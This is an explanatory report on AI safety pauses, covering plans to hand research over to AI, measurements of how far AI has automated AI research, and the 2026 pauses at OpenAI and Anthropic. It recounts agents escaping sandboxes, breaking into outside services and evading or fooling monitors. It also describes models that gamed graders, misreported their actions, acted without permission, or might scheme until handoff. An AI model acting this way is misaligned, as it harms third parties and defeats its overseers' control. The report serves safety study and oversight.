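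In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that start out well aligned would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 30 times human speed, each copy of the AI could do two and a half years of thinking in that month. The estimate assumes a good handoff, so it leaves out the chance that the company has misjudged its AI, which he thinks is a large part of the danger.

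If the company keeps one month in reserve, the longest pauses look like this:

| Who pauses | Lead | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| One company, at the lead of September 2026 | 7 weeks | Just under 3 weeks |
| One company, at the lower end of Plan C in 2025 | 2 months | 1 month |
| All the leading American companies together | 7 months | 6 months |
| One company, at the upper end of the roadmap | 12 months | 11 months |

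Greenblatt thinks people need at least a few months to make handoff safe, which rules out the first row and probably the second. Companies can do some of the work before they pause, and he expects them to do part of it for profit, since customers also want AI that can handle difficult questions well. But a company acting alone with a seven-week lead could not complete this plan unless it had done nearly all the work in advance.

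One month may also be too little. After handoff, the AI systems have to divide their effort between making successors more capable and keeping them aligned. If the two need equal effort, the company moves at half its normal speed, and a one-month lead over a rival moving at full speed lasts two months. If alignment needs ten times as much effort as capability, the lead lasts little more than one month. Greenblatt allows for both cases, and for one in which alignment takes negligible extra effort because researchers solved it before handoff. The AI systems might also gain time by helping governments reach agreements or by sharing safety methods with rivals.

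Rivals will probably adopt methods that slow them down only a little. If the methods slow them down a lot, rivals in a hurry will refuse, and the leader's systems will have to stay ahead of them or get governments to stop them. Greenblatt and Larsen also list sabotage, which could include hacking rivals or even taking over the world. A company that used those methods would be attempting a takeover itself to avoid one by its AI.

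The company also has to decide when it is ready to hand off. Greenblatt and Larsen say that each extra week improves the chance of a good handoff but raises the chance that a rival catches up. Evidence that the AI may be scheming lengthens the pause, and news of a stronger rival shortens it. Under Plan C, the company's standard falls as its lead runs out, so it becomes willing to accept an AI that it would have rejected a month earlier. Alaga and Schuett, by contrast, wanted the standard for resuming to be higher than the standard for stopping.

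Greenblatt and Larsen expect that companies won't pause at the right point or plan a handoff. They think companies will push capabilities too fast and keep people nominally in charge for too long. Eventually nobody will be able to follow what the AI is doing, and the company will have handed over to it without deciding to. With a deliberate handoff, the company at least has to ask at some point whether its AI is ready.

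### A plan that may well fail

Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover." They think the plan is a good way to use very limited time, though they don't think that is enough time to achieve much safety. The company would sometimes continue despite substantial risk because a rival was about to create a greater one, and it might never know how large its own risk was.

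Greenblatt and Larsen hold to this even if the company catches its AI scheming. They say the company should then tell the public, reconsider how it is using the AI and use the evidence to push for Plan A. But governments may not be convinced, or may fail to agree on a slowdown, so they want the company to be ready to keep using systems that are probably scheming, even after catching them repeatedly. This is the hardest part of the plan to accept, and it follows from the assumption that stopping would only let someone worse take over. They also consider having the company stop for good and let its rivals overtake it, but think chief executives are unlikely to agree.

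A company can't easily test in advance whether an AI would betray it at handoff. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gives the example of an AI that intends to do six-month tasks faithfully and then defect when asked to build its successor, so its record would look perfect until that moment. The writer believes, but does not claim to know, that people might be able to detect this intention, and that preventing such deception is at least easier than making AI behave well in circumstances very unlike its training.

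Even if AI systems aren't scheming, they may also improve capabilities much faster than they improve people's understanding of what to do with them. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6 already allows for some of this lag in safety research, but questions about strategy and values may lag further, and the AI systems will have to answer many of them after handoff. He guesses that the main difficulty is getting AI systems that can safely match top experts for a month or so. He expects systems that can do that to extend the period themselves.

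More time would help with all of this. In one version of handoff in *The Checklist*, developers hand over to AI no smarter than top human experts, then aim for more than three years before they need to build anything substantially smarter. Plan C has at most 12 months for the pause and everything after it, so a company on that schedule would have to trust AI systems with the next generation of AI almost as soon as it had decided they were trustworthy.

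### Clymer's plan and the slowdown in AI 2027

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025). He imagines a responsible developer that scales quickly until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Until then, it puts most of its safety effort into preparation. Later, it aims either to build AI trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers or to secure a long coordinated pause. If neither is possible, it may have to give up its position. Clymer and Greenblatt agree that a careful company should not use up its lead early, and both treat handoff as only one option.

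*AI 2027* describes a fictional company in roughly this position. The company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Later it uses a system called Agent-4 that makes its research 50 times faster, but it can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. By then the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in the other it slows down and stops relying on Agent-4.

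Under Greenblatt's rule of keeping a month in reserve, OpenBrain could pause for one month. Taking Agent-4 out of use would set it back more than an ordinary pause, because it would also lose the system that does most of its research. Plan C is meant to avoid that loss by keeping the capable system at work, under supervision, while people decide whether to trust it. If the supervision works, this is a better use of a short lead than taking Agent-4 out of use, but it is much worse if Agent-4 is already working against the company.

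Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from nearly the same starting point. They say they were trying to predict events and were not recommending either course. The slowdown ending therefore describes how a late stop might succeed, but it is not evidence that two months would be enough.

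## How a developer could tell that AI has automated AI research

Under Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, a company pauses when its AI could take over AI research, so someone has to notice when it can. Several figures from 2026 seem relevant. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code and led 26% of its AI research, and some staff thought it made them 12 times as productive. But outside assessors estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right.

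### Share, labour and progress

The share of work is the part of AI research that AI does in place of people. The speed-up of labour is the increase in how much thinking and programming a company's people and AI together do in a month. The speed-up of progress is the increase in how fast the company's models improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that once took 100 days now takes 20 days of human work and eight of AI work, so:

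speed-up of labour = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

Progress speeds up by less than labour does, because experiments still take time and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, 1% more labour adds about a third of a percent to a company's research effort, if the company divides its budget sensibly. As a rough guide, progress would speed up by the cube root of the speed-up in labour. The table applies this guide to invented shares and speeds.

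| Share of work AI does | AI's speed on that share | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 3.7 times |

As with safety research during a pause, faster AI helps only slightly if people still do a fifth of the work. Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the speed-up of labour. A company could therefore see modest effects when AI's share passes 80%, and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

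The share also depends on what the company counts. If programming takes up 30% of research time, and AI writes 80% of the code ten times as fast as people would, research labour becomes only 1.3 times as fast overall.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

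In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index, described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or "collaborated on" more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction.

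Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement, and a modest improvement in Claude could move many similar tasks across it at once. The rise to 26%, though large, therefore doesn't mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold.

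The index also measures what Anthropic lets Claude do, while Greenblatt and Larsen's trigger depends on what the AI could do. Claude did not reach the top level in any area that Anthropic measured. But if a company required a person to approve every experiment, its AI would never reach the top level, even if it no longer needed the person. A developer that relied on a measure of actual use could therefore pass the trigger without noticing.

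OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full day to the total.

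More informatively, OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures indicate, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

Surveys come closest to measuring how much AI speeds up labour. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By autumn, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with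 Claude Mythos 5.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study in which AI tools made engineers less productive. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. Still, the preparation phase of the Plan C roadmap can end once AI speeds up research labour threefold, and Anthropic would have passed that threshold even if its staff overestimated their gains fourfold.

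### Whether AI can do research by itself

AI is already better than people at some research tasks with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

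In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

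Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do the part that people had done there. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

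They rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

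Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. This test is still the closest to Greenblatt and Larsen's trigger, because it covers choosing what to try and when to give up. A company could run it regularly on its own unpublished research, with models that outsiders have not seen.

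Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It had its models suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down a wrong path. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

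METR's time horizon, a common general measure of AI ability, is now of little help. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of METR's test tasks, and it obtained three incompatible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether progress has doubled

The strongest evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

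METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

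Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that the company had not simply been increasing its training computation faster than before.

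If labour is twelve times as fast, as the staff claim, the cube-root guide implies that progress would be about 2.3 times as fast, which is close to the estimate of two. This doesn't confirm either number, since the staff's figure is self-reported and the guide is crude, but the gap between 12 and two is no reason to dismiss both.

Outsiders could hardly have detected the change, because Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. The result also surprised specialists such as Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

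### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A company at twice its old pace might stay there or keep accelerating, and it has much less time to react if it keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would go on speeding up even if a company stopped adding people and computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The acceleration sustains itself if:

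return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch index when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must increase research effort by at least 15%.

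To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI went from having no clear effect on engineering productivity to quadrupling it, each point raised productivity by 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about four. This is well below 15%, and it would be lower still if, as they think, the fourfold figure is too high.

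But it is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing. The later surveys suggest the same. When staff moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, their self-reported gains doubled. At face value, that would meet the 15% condition if the new model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. The true effect on research effort is smaller, because labour is only part of that effort. The calculation is too rough to show whether the threshold is near or far.

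Even an acceleration that meets the condition may not last, because AI might speed up only some kinds of improvement. For example, if software uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the software's speed, and further progress then depends on other kinds of improvement. METR saw no significant bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Full automation is a poor trigger for a pause on its own. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Cunningham and colleagues add that full automation might not start an intelligence explosion if new ideas become hard enough to find.

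### Who measures, and how soon

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify its trigger and "who adjudicates". At present each company judges itself. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

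In September, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was at least 1.5-fold. A company can defend each of these statements and still make a threshold seem further off than it is. It has a motive to do so if crossing the threshold would oblige it to stop. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, although investors might have welcomed news of faster progress.

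Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only if it has a model that could double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's definition uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, whereas METR's baseline starts in March 2024. If progress was already faster by then, doubling METR's baseline would more than meet Anthropic's definition. The choice of baseline can determine whether a company has crossed the threshold, so the company should set the baseline in advance.

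Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence, though an assessor can announce that a company has crossed a threshold without explaining how it did so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but they did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, and no comparable outside assessment exists for Anthropic's rivals.

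Detecting a speedup quickly is harder than getting an honest report of it. If a company had been gaining 15 points a year and suddenly doubled its pace, it would be less than four points above its old trend after three months, while the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone covered 11 points. METR had about a year of faster progress to examine and still could not rule out a factor of 1.3. In the 11 weeks that METR's staff were at Anthropic, a company moving at twice its old pace would make 22 weeks of ordinary progress.

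The company can allow for the delay with a safety margin. Suppose the speed-up of research labour doubles every four months and takes three months to measure. By the time the company sees a result, the true speed-up is about 1.7 times as high. To stop before the speed-up passes five, the bottom of Larsen's range for the trigger, the company must act when it measures a speed-up of three. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of 1.5, as METR allows for its own estimate, the company must act when it measures two.

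The margin moves the pause to a time when AI is less useful for safety research, which weakens the main reason for pausing late. A company with a seven-week lead also has too little time to pause for a false alarm. It would do better to respond to the early reading with less disruptive steps, such as continuous outside measurement and monthly tests of whether its AI can choose its own research, and to pause fully only when its AI starts to pass those tests.

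The same assessors could check whether safety research is speeding up too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for measures of whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. Anthropic says computing power is a rough guide to effort, and the figures do not measure how much the safety work achieved. A company that planned to pause late would need to know how much its safety work was achieving before it gave up the chance to pause early.

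## The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work several times in 2026. Most of these pauses began after AI agents had reached the internet without permission and, in the worst cases, broken into other organisations' computers. None began because a measurement showed that AI was taking over AI research.

| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
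|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face attack | Varied with the work | Security check of each kind of work |
| OpenAI | RL on models meant for deployment | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | Hugging Face attack, early results on Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
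| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Possible Critical cyber capability | About four weeks from 7 August | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent got online | 20 September to 1 October | Attack tests and repairs |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No end date | None, since later models will replace it |
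| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Break-ins during evaluations | Some weeks, over by 31 August | New rules for evaluators |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some | Live monitoring, manual review |
| Anthropic | Start of its next pretraining run | A decision to raise its own standard | At least six weeks, November to January | Better security and alignment |

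### OpenAI in July and August

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI first stopped the kind of activity that had caused the harm. In its research clusters, it paused every run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that it had soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new, better-protected environments.

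OpenAI also paused RL on the latest models it planned to deploy for two weeks. During the pause, it attacked its own research environments, repaired them and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and evaluation that used tools. Under the new rules, if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

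OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its agents' likely part in the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks. OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale throughout, and was still holding back some experimental runs in September.

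The slowdown of Astra overlapped with these pauses but had a different cause. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of early evidence that it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

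By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

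### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large RL run restarted, OpenAI paused again. During training, an agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, and set teams of its own agents to attack its defences.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. They used these to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems, reach the live internet and pass messages to agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

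OpenAI justified resuming by citing the tests, the repairs, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents could still have been able to escape by a difficult route, or by an easy one that the monitors would detect.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. A company that wants to contain its models therefore depends on when outside programmers release their fixes, and those programmers may not know that anyone is relying on them.

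OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, 22 days after the event. A rival that wanted to match the length of OpenAI's pause would have had trouble finding out what it was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, the day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

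### The model that OpenAI shelved

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said this model was a separate case from the ones it had paused. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

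The ordinary pre-release test worked as intended, but OpenAI's decision stopped very little besides the release. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more RL and build later GPT-6 models from it, and Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test for dangerous capabilities would also halt training on every similar model, but GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was in its behaviour, and OpenAI treated it as a defective product.

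### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins. In each evaluation, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

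Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that it had missed in its first search.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models in late July and briefly halted its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, for several weeks. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it used the time to build a classifier, an automatic detector that blocks an escape attempt before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the version for RL so that training would not reward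 the model for evading the classifier.

By 31 August Anthropic had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of its RL. Some high-risk environments still needed human review or a better classifier. Anthropic did not say how much of its training the pause had covered. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, judged the pause to be smaller than OpenAI's two-week one.

In August, Anthropic probably had its higher-risk RL environments on hold, but outsiders could easily have thought that only OpenAI had paused anything. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted the two companies on that basis. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported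 Anthropic's pause. That pause is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement, because a company can pause some training tasks without pausing a model. But the completeness of the public record of pauses depends on what companies choose to disclose.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic made this latest pause because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and not in response to an incident. The pause is close to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted, which was a stop before a larger model exists, but they asked for at least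 six months and this pause lasts at least six weeks.

### What set the pauses off

Six of the nine pauses in the table followed an incident. Only the slowdown of Astra began at a capability threshold that the company had written down in advance.

An incident is a poor trigger for a pause because the harm comes before the pause, and the company may not notice the incident. The break-in by the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, about seven months before Anthropic found it. The same partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, and in each one the internet connection had been left open by mistake. If Anthropic had caught the first case at the time, it could have checked that partner's other evaluations before Mythos 5 ran in one of them.

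The companies relied on incidents because their planned tests had missed the problem. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI had trained a model for very long tasks and let some staff use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and then turned those failures into new tests.

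A developer that responds to less serious warnings can pause earlier and lose less. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model seemed to be trying to please whoever graded it. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from a copy saved before the behavior appeared.

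In April, Anthropic went further and froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Its staff had been adding environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults and put them back only after repairing them. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents in the summer, and that faults it missed contributed to the incidents that did happen.

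### How long was enough

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they had to, Axios reported. She did not think pacing should mean a fixed delay. She saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign and a possible guide for later ones.

Both companies mostly resumed work as specific conditions were met. OpenAI restarted its large run once it had met its new requirements, and Anthropic reopened its environments as they passed review. During a security drive that began in April, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, stopped most new product features, and required each team to meet strict conditions before going back. Most teams had met them by early summer.

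Toner's rule depends on where the safety bar is set, and OpenAI's first bar seems to have been too low. In August the company said it was introducing network controls designed so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It met its own requirements for the large run on 28 August, but in September a configuration error let a model reach the internet. The agents that tested the defences afterwards found several more ways out. OpenAI could have found these in August if it had made the same attack tests a condition for restarting. The pause would not have been much longer, since the September tests and repairs took 11 days.

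The bar also mostly concerned containment. A large company can build better sandboxes, network controls and monitors in weeks. When Anthropic later ran its new live monitors on the summer's incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Changing what the models try to do is harder. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It warned that the simulation's results might not carry over to the real world.

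OpenAI's results were better at first. It built a test that offered tempting ways to cheat, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits this to several long-running alignment projects, and a two-week pause can't have contributed much. The later GPT-6.1 Astra was worse again at staying within its authority.

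The pauses lasted as long as the companies needed to finish the safety work that could be done quickly. If they had waited for models that reliably refuse to break into other people's systems, most of the pauses might still be in effect. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the companies take will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Difficulty verifying alignment is a reason for a longer pause, but it also makes it easier for a company under market pressure to decide that it has done enough.

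### Safety cases before more training

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documentation for every frontier RL run. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk of an activity is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

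Requiring a safety case would reverse the usual burden of proof, because the company would have to stop training unless it could show why it should continue. Before the summer pauses, training went on until something went wrong.

OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Alignment training should make the model unlikely to misbehave. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that block the run. Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, so that it has no reason to disguise it.
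- Containment should stop a model that does misbehave. Developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained copies of the model from the run itself.
- Monitoring should catch whatever gets through. A live system would alert a member of staff and automatically pause the run, and records that nobody can alter would let investigators work out afterwards what happened.

A simple calculation shows how such an argument might work. Suppose that a model tries to escape in one task out of 1,000, that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that the monitors miss one escape in 20. These figures are invented. If the three safeguards fail independently:

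chance of an undetected escape per task = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 million

A training run of 10 million tasks would then have about five undetected escapes, which may be too many for a model that can break into well-protected systems. The developer would have to improve at least one of the layers before continuing.

The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If this happened in half of all escapes, the expected number of undetected escapes would rise from the example's five to 50. A reviewer of a safety case would therefore need to ask what could defeat two safeguards at once.

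Testing containment with copies of the model from the same run would make pauses shorter and more frequent. The developer would train for a while, use the latest copy to attack the sandbox, fix the weaknesses it found and resume training. Each pause would test the defences against the current model's abilities. These tests would take place before any escape, unlike OpenAI's September tests, which followed one.

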